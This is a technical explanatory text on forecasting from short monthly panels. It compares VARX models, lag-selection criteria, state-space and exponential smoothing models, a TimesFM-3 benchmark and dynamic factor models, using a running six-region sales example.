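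In the previous section's fuel price example, knowing fuel price growth exactly lowered the error variance in South from 1.36 to 1.00, a cut of 26%. If the extra predictors contributed no more than that, a VARX(2, 1) on 60 months would still do slightly worse than the AR(1). Adding only the fuel price to the AR(1) would break even with a cut of about 2%, so the fuel price forecast with an RMSFE of 2.5, which cut the variance by 8%, would be worth including.

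The break-even for the VARX(2, 1) falls as the panel gets longer, from 60% with 30 months to 27% with 60, 13% with 120 and 2% with 800, roughly the length of FRED-MD. A VARX that beats an AR(1) on the full FRED-MD could easily do worse than the AR(1) on five years of the same series.

A forecaster can do this kind of calculation before estimating anything. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) gives the share of a target's variance that a regression must explain before it can be expected to beat the target's own average. For 16 predictors and 58 rows, that share is about 31%, even when no month has unusual predictor values. The formula is for separate cases left out one at a time, so it is also only a guide for monthly data.

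### Choosing the number of lags

Most forecasters choose the number of lags with an information criterion, a score that adds a penalty for coefficients to a measure of fit. The model with the lowest score wins. For one equation with mean squared residual v, n rows and k coefficients, the usual criteria are:

- Akaike information criterion: AIC = ln v + 2k/n
- Bayesian information criterion: BIC = ln v + k ln(n)/n
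- Hurvich and Tsai's small-sample correction: AICc = ln v + 2(k + 1)/(n − k − 2)

For a whole VAR, the AIC and BIC replace ln v with the log determinant of the residual covariance matrix, and k is the total number of coefficients in all the equations. The Hannan–Quinn criterion (HQ) has a penalty between those of the AIC and BIC.

The comparison is fair only if every model uses the same months. In the running example, a maximum of six lags leaves months 7 to 60, or 54 rows. Suppose the AR(1) has an error variance of 1.00, one lag of all the series lowers it to 0.80, and further lags don't reduce it any more. The table uses the average mean squared residual each model would then have.

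| Model | k | Mean squared residual | AIC | BIC | AICc | Expected squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| VARX(1, 1) | 11 | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| VARX(2, 1) | 17 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| VARX(6, 1) | 41 | 0.19 | −0.13 | 1.38 | 5.99 | 3.53 |

The AIC is lowest for the VARX(6, 1), whose expected squared error is more than three times that of the AR(1). The BIC and AICc are lowest for the AR(1), so choosing by either one misses only the 3% gain available from the VARX(1, 1).

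The AIC fails here because its penalty is at most 2 when k is no larger than n. As k approaches n, the residuals shrink towards zero and ln v falls without limit. The AICc penalty grows without limit, so it rules out nearly saturated models.

Leeb measured these distortions by converting each criterion back to the scale of squared errors and treating it as an estimate of the squared forecast error. The AIC estimate is about e^(2k/n)(1 − k/n)² times the true value. With 54 rows, that factor is 0.88 for the VARX(2, 1) and only 0.26 for the VARX(6, 1). The BIC and AICc overstate the error, by factors of about 1.65 and 1.31 for the VARX(2, 1), so choosing a model by either one can rule out a larger model that would forecast better.

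Leeb recommends generalised cross-validation or a criterion called Sₚ, which is

Sₚ = (sum of squared residuals / (n − k)) × (n − 1)/(n − 1 − k)

On the average residuals in the table, Sₚ is 1.04, 1.01, 1.18 and 3.53, matching the last column. Values from an actual sample would be much noisier. The VARX(6, 1) has only 13 more rows than coefficients, so its estimated error variance could easily be 40% too high or too low. No criterion can reliably detect a 3% difference between the AR(1) and the VARX(1, 1) from 54 rows.

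### Evidence from simulations

The AIC's reputation for choosing too many lags in any sample applies mainly to single series. Gonzalo and Pitarakis, in *Lag Length Estimation in Large Dimensional Systems*, show that with a very long record and three series, the probability that the AIC is lower with one surplus lag than with the correct number is about 3.5%. The same formula gives well under 0.1% for six series.

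In short samples, the trouble comes from the longest model considered. Gonzalo and Pitarakis use a correction by Sims, which implies that the improvement in measured fit from surplus lags is inflated by a factor of about T/(T − d), where T is the number of months and d is the number of coefficients per equation in the longest model. The AIC's penalty is twice the improvement expected in a very long sample, so when d is more than half of T, the factor exceeds two and the AIC will on average prefer the longest model to the true one. They calculate that with ten series and a maximum of seven lags, the AIC needs more than 140 observations to avoid this, the HQ 104 and the BIC 90. This explains why Ho and Sorensen, who allowed up to four lags in a seven-series system, found that the AIC kept choosing four.

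With 60 months of data, the AIC's limit is 30 coefficients per equation. The running example has 29 with four lags and 35 with five, so a forecaster using the AIC should consider at most four. The BIC's limit is about 45 coefficients, or six lags. These limits guard only against choosing the longest model, and the formula for forecast errors suggests stopping at one or two lags.

Gonzalo and Pitarakis also simulated a ten-series system with one true lag and tested whether a second lag improved the fit. In theory, the test statistic should exceed 124 in 5% of samples. In the simulations, the value exceeded in 5% of samples was 184 with 90 observations, 158 with 150, 143 with 250 and 130 with 1,000. With 90 observations, the AIC would add the second lag only if the statistic passed 200, and the BIC only if it passed roughly 450, so even the AIC would rarely have added the surplus lag. This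 supports setting a low maximum number of lags.

Choosing too few lags is also a common error. Gonzalo and Pitarakis found that all the criteria tend to do this in large systems, the BIC most strongly. Hellstern and Shojaie (2025), in *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion*, simulated a single series with two true lags and a ten-series system with three. For the single series, the AIC chose the right number only about 60% of the time with 2,000 observations, and hardly improved with 5,000. For the ten-series system, the AIC was almost always right with 2,000 or more observations, while the BIC and HQ did poorly in small samples.

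Earlier simulations by Lütkepohl on systems of two and three series favoured the BIC and HQ. Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2018) review this literature in *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression* and cite a finding that no criterion works well in small samples. They also object to giving every series the same number of lags, because it has little economic justification.

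Ivanov and Kilian (2001), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag-Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, found that the AIC gave the most accurate impulse responses (estimates of how each series reacts over time to a shock) in monthly VARs at realistic sample sizes. But estimating these responses well may require long lags that a forecaster doesn't need, and most published monthly VARs use far more than 60 months of data.

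Even if a second lag has small real effects, leaving it out may give better forecasts from 58 months of data. For the running example, it is sensible to allow at most two lags and choose the number with the AICc or BIC. A forecaster who thinks longer lags matter can keep them and shrink their coefficients towards zero with a prior or penalty, such as a Minnesota prior or the lasso.

### Persistence that looks too weak

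Least squares also tends to underestimate how persistent a series is, meaning how slowly it returns to its average. In a short record, the estimated average is pulled towards the values the series happened to take, so departures from it look briefer than they are. With n months of data, the bias in the estimate of an AR(1) coefficient φ is approximately −(1 + 3φ)/n, a standard result due to Maurice Kendall.

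With φ = 0.9 and 59 rows, the bias is −0.06, and the average estimate is about 0.84. The bias matters little one month ahead but a lot at longer horizons. If the series is 10 units above its average, the true model forecasts 7.3 units above average after three months and 2.8 after twelve. The biased model forecasts 5.9 and 1.2. Iterated forecasts therefore tend to return to the average too quickly.

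The bias is smaller for less persistent series such as growth rates. With φ = 0.3, it is −0.03. The bias also depends on the estimator. Hellstern and Shojaie use least squares partly because it is less biased in small samples than the Yule–Walker method, which works from the correlations between a series and its own past.

### Outliers

A single extreme episode can dominate a short sample. Suppose monthly growth, measured as a deviation from its average, has variance 1 and φ = 0.5. It falls to −10 in one month and rebounds to 8 in the next, much as many series did in spring 2020. Growth is average in the month before the collapse and the month after the rebound. In 59 pairs of consecutive months, the 56 ordinary pairs contribute about 28 to the sum of products and 56 to the sum of squares. The collapse and rebound contribute −80 and 164. The estimate of φ changes from 0.5 to (28 − 80)/(56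 + 164), or about −0.24, so the model would forecast below-average growth after every above-average month.

Tipton's analysis shows why this may not show up in the residuals. A row's leverage measures how strongly its predictors pull the fitted equation towards that row. If the analyst refits the equation without a row, the error in predicting that row equals its original residual divided by one minus its leverage. In this example, the row with the collapse as its predictor has leverage of about 0.47, against an average of 0.03, so the error in predicting it would be almost twice its residual.

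In Tipton's simulated designs with 100 rows and 10 predictors, skewed predictors raised the largest leverage from 0.11 to 0.68. On average, they also cut the design's efficiency to 0.75, so estimation added a third more error than with evenly spread predictors. Skewed predictors that were also correlated, as economic series usually are, cut efficiency to 0.55.

A VARX is more exposed to extreme values than an AR(1) because those of all six regions enter every equation and remain as predictors for as many months as the model has lags. The simplest remedy is to leave out the affected rows. For a VARX(2, 1), dropping March to May 2020 as targets and as lags removes five rows and raises the error multiplier from 1.42 to 1.48, a small enough increase to accept for removing distortions as large as the one above. A 60-month panel that ends in late 2026 starts after spring 2020, but a 90-month panel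 includes those months.

### Structural breaks

The relationships between variables can change, for example when a competitor enters the market or a central bank adopts a new policy. If this happens after month 24 of the running example, only the last 36 months describe the current relationships. Dropping the earlier months raises the VARX(2, 1)'s error multiplier from 1.42 to 2.06 and the break-even against an AR(1) from 27% to 48%.

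Keeping the months before a break biases the coefficients, but dropping them increases estimation error. For the VARX(2, 1), dropping 24 months is worthwhile only if the bias would add more than 0.63σ² to the squared error. A simple model is easier to adapt after a break. The AR(1)'s multiplier rises only from 1.04 to 1.06, so dropping the old months can be worthwhile even if the break is minor.

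*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) proposes a way to choose the estimation window from the data for regressions that use estimated factors. The method estimates the forecast loss for each window length and picks the length with the lowest loss. But it first needs a pilot window much longer than the window being considered, which is hard to get from 60 months of data.

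### Choosing predictors on the same data

The formulas so far assume that the forecaster chose the predictors before looking at the data. In practice, a forecaster may try many predictors and keep those that fit well. For one region's equation, three lags of the five other regions and the two drivers make 21 candidates. If none of them has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. The information criteria do not correct for this search, because they count only the coefficients in the final model.

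Selecting a VARX means comparing more models than selecting a VAR. Nicholson and colleagues point out in the VARX-L paper that selection with information criteria requires fitting every combination of lags for the targets and the outside variables. With one to four lags of the targets and zero to three of the outside variables, that is 16 models. Choosing among them by their errors on a few held-out months can also be unreliable, because the comparison rests on so little data.

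Irrelevant predictors do the most harm when they later shift. If fuel prices have no effect on sales but the sample happens to give them a coefficient of 0.1, a 10-point jump in fuel price growth wrongly moves the sales forecast by 1 point. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) simulated such breaks in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*. In one setting, where the break affected only irrelevant predictors, a model with all the predictors had a mean squared forecast error of 6.71, even though it used their true future values. Selecting predictors by significance tests cut the error to 3.19, but an autoregression of the target alone had an error of 1.15.

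When the break affected relevant predictors instead, the autoregression's error was about 54, compared with 11 for the model that used all the predictors and their true future values. That advantage disappeared when the model had to forecast the predictors, because its forecasts of them also missed the break. A forecaster with 60 months should therefore choose a few predictors on economic grounds before checking how well they fit the data, and prefer those whose future values are known.

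## Single-series and state-space models as the cautious choice

A forecaster can avoid most of a VARX's estimation error by forecasting each series mainly from its own past. In the running example, each region would have its own model with one or two parameters instead of 17 coefficients. Estimating 17 coefficients on 58 months is certain to introduce error, but including the other regions may not improve the forecasts. Their past sales help most if some regions reliably move before others. If all six regions react to a tax change in the same month, last month's sales in the other five add little to what a region's own sales already show. With separate models, a data error in one region also cannot affect the forecasts for the rest.

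R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series* notes that the AIC usually selects very simple models when a single series is short. But the AIC went wrong in the running example because some of the VARXs had nearly as many coefficients as months. The post also finds no justification for the common rule that an ARIMA model, which combines differencing with a series' own past values and past forecast errors, needs at least 30 observations.

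A single-series model can still include an outside driver with known future values, such as an announced tax change, by estimating one more coefficient.

### The local level model and the Kalman filter

Monthly sales are often a noisy reading of an underlying level that changes slowly. The local level model describes this with two equations:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ

The observation equation, on the first line, relates sales yₜ to the unobserved level μₜ and one-off noise εₜ, such as a week of bad weather. The state equation, on the second line, describes how the level changes from month to month through lasting shocks ηₜ, such as a new competitor. Models with these two equations are called state-space models, and their unobserved quantities are called states.

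The forecaster has to judge how much of each surprise is lasting, which depends on the signal-to-noise ratio q, the variance of η divided by the variance of ε. Some papers report the ratio of standard deviations instead.

The Kalman filter estimates the level month by month. Rudolf Kalman developed it while working at a research institute in Baltimore, according to *The Kalman Filter*, an online textbook chapter. Suppose the noise variance is 4 and the variance of the level's monthly change is 1, so q = 0.25. Before month 60, the estimated level is 100 and the variance of its error is 2.56. Sales then turn out to be 105. The filter takes these steps:

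1. The forecast was 100, so the forecast error is 5. Its expected variance was 2.56 + 4 = 6.56.
2. The gain, the share of the error to treat as lasting, is 2.56 / 6.56 = 0.39.
3. The new estimate of the level is 100 + 0.39 × 5 = 101.95, and its error variance falls to (1 − 0.39) × 2.56 = 1.56.
4. The forecast for month 61 is also 101.95. The level may change before then, so its error variance rises to 1.56 + 1 = 2.56.

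The variance is back where it started, so the gain will be 0.39 next month as well. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the formula for this steady gain:

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

At q = 0.25 the gain is 0.39, so each new forecast moves 39% of the way from the old forecast towards the newest observation. If q is very large, the gain approaches 1 and the model becomes the last-value forecast. If q is zero, the level never changes and the forecast is the average of all past months.

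A forecaster who knows nothing about the level before month 1 can give it an infinite starting variance, called a diffuse start. The gain is then 1 in the first month, 0.56, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.40 in the next four, and close to 0.39 by month 6. With 60 months of data, the start hardly affects the final forecast, though its effect lasts longer when q is tiny.

### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing forecasts next month as a weighted average of this month's figure and this month's forecast:

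fₜ₊₁ = αyₜ + (1 − α)fₜ

With α = 0.39, the forecast for month 61 is 0.39 × 105 + 0.61 × 100 = 101.95, the same as the Kalman filter's. The latest month gets 39% of the weight, the month before 24%, then 15% and 9%, and the last six months together get 95%. Petropoulos and colleagues date the method to 1944, when Robert G. Brown used a mechanical computing device to help locate submarines. They note that it is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,1,1), a model of monthly changes that includes last month's forecast error.

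OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* writes the method with a single error that affects both the observation and the level. Both versions give the same forecasts when their gains are equal. In either version, the forecast uses every past month but depends on only one estimated number besides the starting level, whereas a VARX(2, 1) needs 17 numbers to use two months.

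### Trend, season and outside drivers

A forecaster can add components to the local level model one at a time. The local linear trend model adds a slope that can change slowly. This adds one variance to estimate, but the forecast error from a wrong slope grows with the horizon. If the slope is 0.3 units a month too high, the twelve-month-ahead forecast is 3.6 units too high. Many forecasters therefore damp the trend. If the slope shrinks by 10% each month, the same slope error makes the forecast only 1.9 units too high.

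A single-series model of strongly seasonal sales needs many more parameters than the local level model. According to a page on R-universe, a site that hosts software for the R language, the seasonal version of exponential smoothing needs a starting level, a starting slope, twelve seasonal values and three smoothing parameters. That is 17 numbers, as many as in one equation of the VARX(2, 1), which is why such a model needs at least 17 months of data. The forecaster can reduce the number of parameters by using seasonally adjusted data or by keeping the seasonal pattern fixed.

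The forecaster can include an outside driver by adding a term such as βxₜ to the observation equation. The model still needs a forecast of the driver, as a VARX does.

### Gaps, revisions and changing coefficients

The Kalman filter doesn't need missing months to be filled in. If sales for month 60 are missing, the filter skips the update, the forecast stays at 100 and the variance of the level's error rises from 2.56 to 3.56. The gain for month 61 is then 3.56 / 7.56 = 0.47, so that month's observation gets more weight. In a VARX(2, 1), one missing value removes that month from the region's own equation and the next two months from all six equations, unless the forecaster fills the gap first.

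The same property helps when data arrive late. A model of several series can update its estimates from the regions that have reported and add the others later. It can also combine monthly and quarterly series.

A state-space model needs an extra state to account for data revisions. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a state-space model in which each month's first published figure contains an error that later releases gradually remove. With the default setting, 65% of that error remains after 30 days and about 8% after 180 days, so the model gives the newest figures less weight than it would without revisions. Ahmed tested the approach only on simulated data, so its value for real forecasts is still unknown.

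The model also gives forecast intervals, which widen with the horizon because the level can keep moving. In the worked example, the 80% interval extends 3.3 units either side of the forecast at one month ahead and 5.4 units at twelve months. These intervals are somewhat too narrow in a short sample because they are calculated as if the two variances were known.

Finally, coefficients can change over time. Suppose fuel prices affect sales less each year as delivery firms switch to electric vans. The forecaster can make β a state that drifts from month to month, but this adds a variance that is hard to estimate from 60 months of data. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) found in simulations that regression-based methods often overstate how much a coefficient moves when the true movement is small, and that the problem is worse in small samples.

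### Where estimation goes wrong

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate the variances, picks the values that make the observed data most probable. It often estimates a small variance as exactly zero. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (2020) reviews simulations by Stock and Watson of a local level model with 500 observations and a noise standard deviation of 1. When the true standard deviation of the level's changes was 0.002, the estimate was exactly zero in 60% of samples with a diffuse start and in 91% when the starting level was estimated as an extra parameter. When the true value was 0.04, these shares fell to about 2% and 7%.

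The frequencies depend mainly on the standard deviation of the change multiplied by the number of observations. With 60 months, the 60% figure would therefore apply to a standard deviation of about 0.017 and the 2% figure to one of about 0.33. The standard deviation in the worked example is 0.5, so it is fairly safe.

A zero estimate is often harmless for forecasting. If the level barely moves, the average of all 60 months is almost the best possible forecast. Accuracy suffers more when the level moves modestly. If the standard deviation of its monthly changes is 0.1, a zero estimate raises the one-month-ahead RMSFE by about 5%, and the forecast interval no longer widens with the horizon.

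Another problem is that the likelihood is flat, so very different variances fit the data almost equally well. In the worked example, using a gain of 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.39 raises the one-month-ahead RMSFE by less than 1%. Over 60 months, the log-likelihood would differ by only about 0.5 on average, while a standard 95% test requires a difference of 1.9. This is too little data to distinguish between signal-to-noise ratios of 0.13 and 0.5.

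This is reassuring for one-month-ahead forecasts but not for long-range intervals. At twelve months, the 80% interval extends 4.6 units either side of the forecast with a gain of 0.3, and 6.4 units with a gain of 0.5. A forecaster who needs such intervals should report a range or take the gain from longer series for similar products.

### The 2026 TimesFM-3 comparison

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared single-series methods with TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecaster that Google released in August 2026. They drew 1,000 monthly series from M4, a large forecasting competition, and kept only series with at least 120 months of history. The median history was 281 months. Each method forecast the next 18 months from up to three origins.

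The score is the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's mean absolute error by that of the seasonal last-value forecast on the earlier data. TimesFM-3 scored 0.914, automatic ARIMA 0.923, automatic exponential smoothing 0.951 and the seasonal last-value forecast 1.280. An average of three simple methods did best, at 0.907. It combined ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the theta method, which amounts to exponential smoothing with a drift. TimesFM-3 did not differ from ARIMA or the average by a statistically significant margin.

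These histories are much longer than 60 months, but Ebrahim and colleagues also repeated the forecasts for the final 18 months using only the latest part of each history.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
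| Average of three simple methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Seasonal last value | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With 24 months of data, TimesFM-3's error was about 5% lower than that of an average of a few simple forecasts. With 48 months, the two were equally accurate. Using 48 months instead of the full history raised the average's error by only 3%, so these methods reach most of their accuracy with little data. It raised the error of automatic ARIMA, which chooses among many more specifications, by about 8%. For a 60-month panel, averaging a few simple forecasts looks safer than choosing one of them.

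The study's simulations show why 24 months are too few to estimate a seasonal model, even when it is the correct one. On seasonal data generated by an exponential smoothing model, automatic exponential smoothing never selected a seasonal form with 24 months. It scored 3.03, worse than the seasonal last-value forecast's 1.14. With 48 months, it scored 0.74, better than the seasonal last-value forecast's 1.11.

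Choosing the specification automatically also increased errors. On three kinds of non-seasonal data with 24 months, automatic ARIMA's errors were 10% to 14% larger than those of an ARIMA model with the correct lags set in advance. In another simulation, the level jumped by ten times the noise standard deviation. The jump inflated the simple methods' variance estimates so much that their 80% intervals contained at least 97% of outcomes.

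In the main simulations, which forecast 12 months ahead, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for the same kind and length of series. Each simple method's error was at least 2.2 times the best for some kind and length of series, mostly seasonal series with 24 months of data. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56 when the researchers drew each series' parameters at random. In forecasts 25 to 48 months ahead, its worst ratio was 1.80, against 1.41 for automatic ARIMA, even excluding series that grow and then level off. TimesFM-3 is therefore a good safeguard for very short seasonal series at horizons of up to about a year, but its licence does not allow commercial use, so a company cannot use it to forecast its own sales.

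Ebrahim and colleagues could not rule out that TimesFM-3 was trained on M4 data, so they also compared forecasts of 101 FRED-MD series for January 2025 to June 2026, after the model's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA scored 0.540 and TimesFM-3 0.607, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each method had 20 years of history, so this test is weak evidence about short panels.

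Every method in the study forecast one series at a time. The study is therefore good evidence about which single-series method to use, but it cannot show whether information from related series would have helped.

### How much the series may share

A VARX can be written as a state-space model, so it makes little sense to ask whether a state-space model beats a VARX. In a VARX(1, 0), the states are the six regions' sales, the state equation is the VARX equation, and the observation equation adds no noise. Petropoulos and colleagues explain that the state-space form also covers ARIMA models and dynamic factor models, in which a few unobserved factors evolve over time. These models differ in the restrictions they place on the state and observation equations.

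The name "state space" also causes confusion with neural networks such as Mamba, whose "state space" layers pass a hidden state from one step to the next through similar equations. These layers usually have no noise terms and no Kalman filter, and the networks learn very large numbers of weights from large datasets, so they are not a cautious choice for 60 months of data.

The main dispute is over how much the series should share. Six separate local level models have 12 variances. Allowing noise and level changes to be correlated across regions requires two covariance matrices with 21 distinct entries each, or 42 parameters in all. If all six regions follow one shared level and differ only by fixed amounts and their own noise, the model needs only seven variances. The regions are then cointegrated, because the gaps between them vary around fixed averages.

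Sharing a level helps because six noisy readings estimate it better than one. In the worked example, if the regions share a level and their noise is independent, using all six lowers the one-month-ahead RMSFE by about 9%. But if each region's level drifts independently, the shared-level model's RMSFE after 60 months is about 80% higher than that of separate models. Five years of data would usually reveal drift that large, but might not reveal smaller drift.

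There is evidence that related series often share a few movements. Creal, Medeiros and Sarlo (2026), in *Conditionally linear, matrix normal state space models*, found that a small number of factors captured the joint dynamics of many economic series across the 50 US states. Their method also suggests a way to share less than a whole level. Suppose a company sells two products in six regions, which makes 12 series. An unrestricted covariance table has 78 free numbers. If the covariance pattern across regions is the same for both products, one small table for products and one for regions can replace it, with 23 free numbers in total.

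Parameters are often safer to share than levels. A forecaster can estimate one gain from all 360 sales figures and still give each region its own level. The regions can also share a seasonal pattern, which is then estimated from 30 Januaries instead of five. The benefit is smaller than those counts suggest, because one unusually cold January may affect all six regions. But if the regions sell the same product in a similar climate, sharing the seasonal pattern is probably the best first step.

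## Factor models with several lags

Six regions that sell the same product probably share many of their busy and quiet months, because demand for the product rises and falls in all of them. In a factor model, each series responds with its own strength to one or more unobserved common series, called factors, and the rest of its movement is specific to that series. The forecaster estimates the factors, forecasts from them and mostly ignores the rest.

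### The case for compression

Suppose one factor accounts for 40% of the variance of standardised sales growth in every region, and the other 60% is noise that is independent across regions and months. The factor follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8. Any two regions then have a correlation of 0.4, and all 36 coefficients of the best VAR with one lag equal about 0.11. With 59 rows, the least squares estimates would have standard errors of about 0.14, so roughly one in five would have the wrong sign.

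If the forecaster instead averages growth across the six regions and regresses a region's growth next month on that average, the true coefficient is 0.64 and the estimate's standard error is about 0.16. In this example, averaging loses none of the information about the factor in last month's six figures, and each equation has one slope to estimate instead of six.

Compressing the series into factors also makes overfitting less likely, because the factor weights depend only on how the series move together and, unlike a VARX's coefficients, are not fitted to the target. A forecaster can add series to the panel without adding coefficients to the forecasting equation.

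*Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (Stock and Watson, 2002) makes the case for large panels. Economists often forecast inflation from real economic activity, but it is unclear whether unemployment, capacity utilisation or the gap between actual and potential output measures activity best. Stock and Watson pooled 215 monthly US series instead of choosing among them. They forecast four measures of activity and four price indexes 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, starting in January 1970 and re-estimating everything each month. Six factors accounted for 39% of the variance of the 215 series, and one or two were usually enough for good forecasts.

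### Three places for lags

A factor model can include lags in the factors' own dynamics, the loadings and the forecasting regression. In the equations below, fₜ is the list of q factors in month t.

The factors can follow a VAR(p):

fₜ = Φ₁fₜ₋₁ + … + Φₚfₜ₋ₚ + ηₜ

The factor's lags describe how long a common upswing lasts. The forecaster iterates the factor equation to the target month and multiplies the forecast factor by each region's loading.

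Each series can respond to past factors as well as current ones:

yᵢₜ = λᵢ₀fₜ + λᵢ₁fₜ₋₁ + … + λᵢₛfₜ₋ₛ + eᵢₜ

where eᵢₜ is the noise particular to series i. Lagged loadings allow some series to react later than others. Suppose sales in the port respond to demand at once and sales inland respond a month later. Next month's inland sales then depend on this month's factor, which the forecaster can already estimate, so the forecast does not require a forecast of the factor.

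Finally, the forecasting regression can include lags of the factors and of the target:

yᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ = a + β₁fₜ + … + βₘfₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + γ₁yᵢₜ + … + γₗyᵢ,ₜ₋ₗ₊₁ + εᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ

In this factor-augmented regression, the target's own lags pick up any persistence that the factors miss. Stock and Watson used this direct regression for every horizon because a VAR for several factors has many coefficients. An AR(1) for a single factor adds only one coefficient, so iterating is usually the better choice on 60 months of data.

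Their results give little support for many lags. In one version, the BIC chose among 84 combinations of one to four factors, one to three lags of the factors and up to six lags of the target. Two factors with no lags of any kind usually did about as well. For employment twelve months ahead, the RMSFE relative to an autoregression was 0.88 for the two-factor model and 0.95 for the version with selected lags.

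The results differed for consumer prices, where adding lagged inflation to the one-factor model reduced the relative RMSFE at twelve months from 1.26 to 0.80. A series with strong persistence of its own therefore needs its own lags.

### Extra lags as extra factors

A model with lagged loadings can be rewritten as a model with more factors and no lagged loadings. In the port example, let F₁ = fₜ and F₂ = fₜ₋₁. Port sales then load on F₁ and inland sales on F₂, so the equations for the series contain no lags. In general, q factors with s lagged loadings become up to q(s + 1) factors without lagged loadings, so two factors with two lagged loadings become up to six.

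This rewriting lets a forecaster estimate a model with lags by principal components, a method that uses same-month correlations. The rewriting requires a finite number of lags, a restriction that Stock and Watson accept to keep the method simple.

The two forms differ in how many numbers the forecaster must estimate. If fₜ follows an AR(1) with coefficient φ, the rewritten factors follow

F₁ₜ = φF₁ₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

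F₂ₜ = F₁ₜ₋₁

and φ is the only unknown. A forecaster who extracts two principal components and fits a VAR(1) to them estimates four coefficients, because nothing in the method indicates that one factor is a delayed copy of the other. If a short panel seems to need a second factor, it is worth checking whether some regions simply lag the rest.

Another option is to add last month's values of every series to the panel as extra columns before extracting the factors. Stock and Watson tried this with 149 series. It did not improve their forecasts, and it often made them slightly worse for both prices and activity.

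### Principal components, then a regression

Principal components choose the factors and loadings that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the data and the factors' contribution:

Σᵢ Σₜ (yᵢₜ − λᵢfₜ)²

For the running example, the steps are:

1. Transform the six series to make them stationary, then standardise them.
2. Calculate their 6 × 6 correlation matrix and its eigenvectors, the combinations that the matrix only stretches. Each has an eigenvalue, the amount of stretching, and the six eigenvalues sum to 6.
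3. Take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as the loadings. Multiply each month's six values by these weights and add them up, which gives the factor for that month.
4. Regress next month's target on the estimated factor and the target's current value, using months 1 to 59.
5. Put the values for month 60 into the regression to forecast month 61.

When every pair of the six regions has a correlation of 0.4, the weights are equal, and the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 3.0 and five of 0.6. The factor estimate accounts for half (3.0/6) of the panel's variance. Its sign and scale are arbitrary, since doubling the factor and halving the loadings gives the same fitted values. This doesn't affect the forecasts as long as the forecaster re-estimates the regression along with the factor.

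The regression in step 4 has two predictors. By Sawyer's formula, estimating its coefficients multiplies the squared forecast error by 1.05, compared with 1.42 for the VARX(2, 1). To beat an AR(1), the factor would need to remove only about 2% of the variance that the AR(1) leaves unexplained. However, the formula treats the factor as known, which is a poor assumption with six series.

### Maximum likelihood

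The alternative is to write the factor model in state-space form and estimate everything together. The factor is the state, its AR(1) is the state equation, and the equation with the loadings is the observation equation. This is usually called a dynamic factor model. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates it by alternating between the factor and the parameters:

1. Start from the principal-component estimates of the loadings, the noise variances and the factor's autoregressive coefficient.
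2. Run the Kalman filter forwards through the 60 months, then run a smoother backwards, which revises each month's estimate using later months. This gives an expected value and an error variance for the factor in every month.
3. Regress each series on the factor to update its loading and noise variance, and regress the factor on its own past to update the autoregressive coefficient. These regressions add the factor's error variance to its squared values, because treating the factor as exactly known would bias the results.
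4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising. It can never fall from one round to the next.

Suppose the estimated factor in month 60 is 1.2, its autoregressive coefficient is 0.8, and a region has a loading of 0.63. The region's forecast in standardised units is 0.63 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.60 for next month and 0.63 × 0.8³ × 1.2 = 0.39 three months ahead. If the region's growth has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2, the growth forecasts are 2.2 and 1.8.

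Stock and Watson avoided this method for large panels because it requires an iterative search over many parameters. With six series, the computation is trivial. The method also gives less weight to noisy regions and uses earlier months to help measure the current factor. In the example with correlations of 0.4, the error variance of the estimated factor is 20% of the factor's variance with only the current month's data and 16% with the Kalman filter.

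It also has weaknesses in small panels. The usual version assumes that the noise is independent across series. In a large panel it matters little if this assumption is wrong, but with six regions, bad weather shared by two neighbours can pull the factor towards their sales. The likelihood can also peak where one region's noise variance is zero, so that the "common" factor is just that region's sales.

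The two-step method estimates the parameters from principal components and then runs the Kalman filter and smoother once. Poghosyan and Poghosyan (2021), in *On the Applicability of Dynamic Factor Models for Forecasting Real GDP Growth*, compared factors from several methods on 42 Armenian series covering 96 quarters, which is closer to a short panel than the data in most published tests. Factors from the two-step and maximum-likelihood methods gave the best growth forecasts, but the differences between models were not statistically significant.

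### Missing months

Principal components analysis requires a complete table, so Stock and Watson use a version of the EM algorithm to fill the gaps. The forecaster fills each missing value with a first guess, estimates the factors and loadings, replaces each guess with the value computed from them, and repeats the last two steps until the values converge.

Suppose five regions report growth of 1.0 standard deviation in month 60 and the sixth has not reported. For simplicity, we keep the loadings equal and fixed, and we start with a guess of zero for the sixth region. The model's estimate for that region is then the average of the six values, 0.83. Replacing the guess with 0.83 gives an average of 0.97, the next round gives 0.995, and the guess converges to 1.0, the average of the five reports.

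The Kalman filter estimates the factor from the five regions that have reported. Its figure for the sixth is lower, 0.77 if the model uses only month 60, because part of the strong result in the other five may be noise. With hundreds of series, the two figures would be almost identical.

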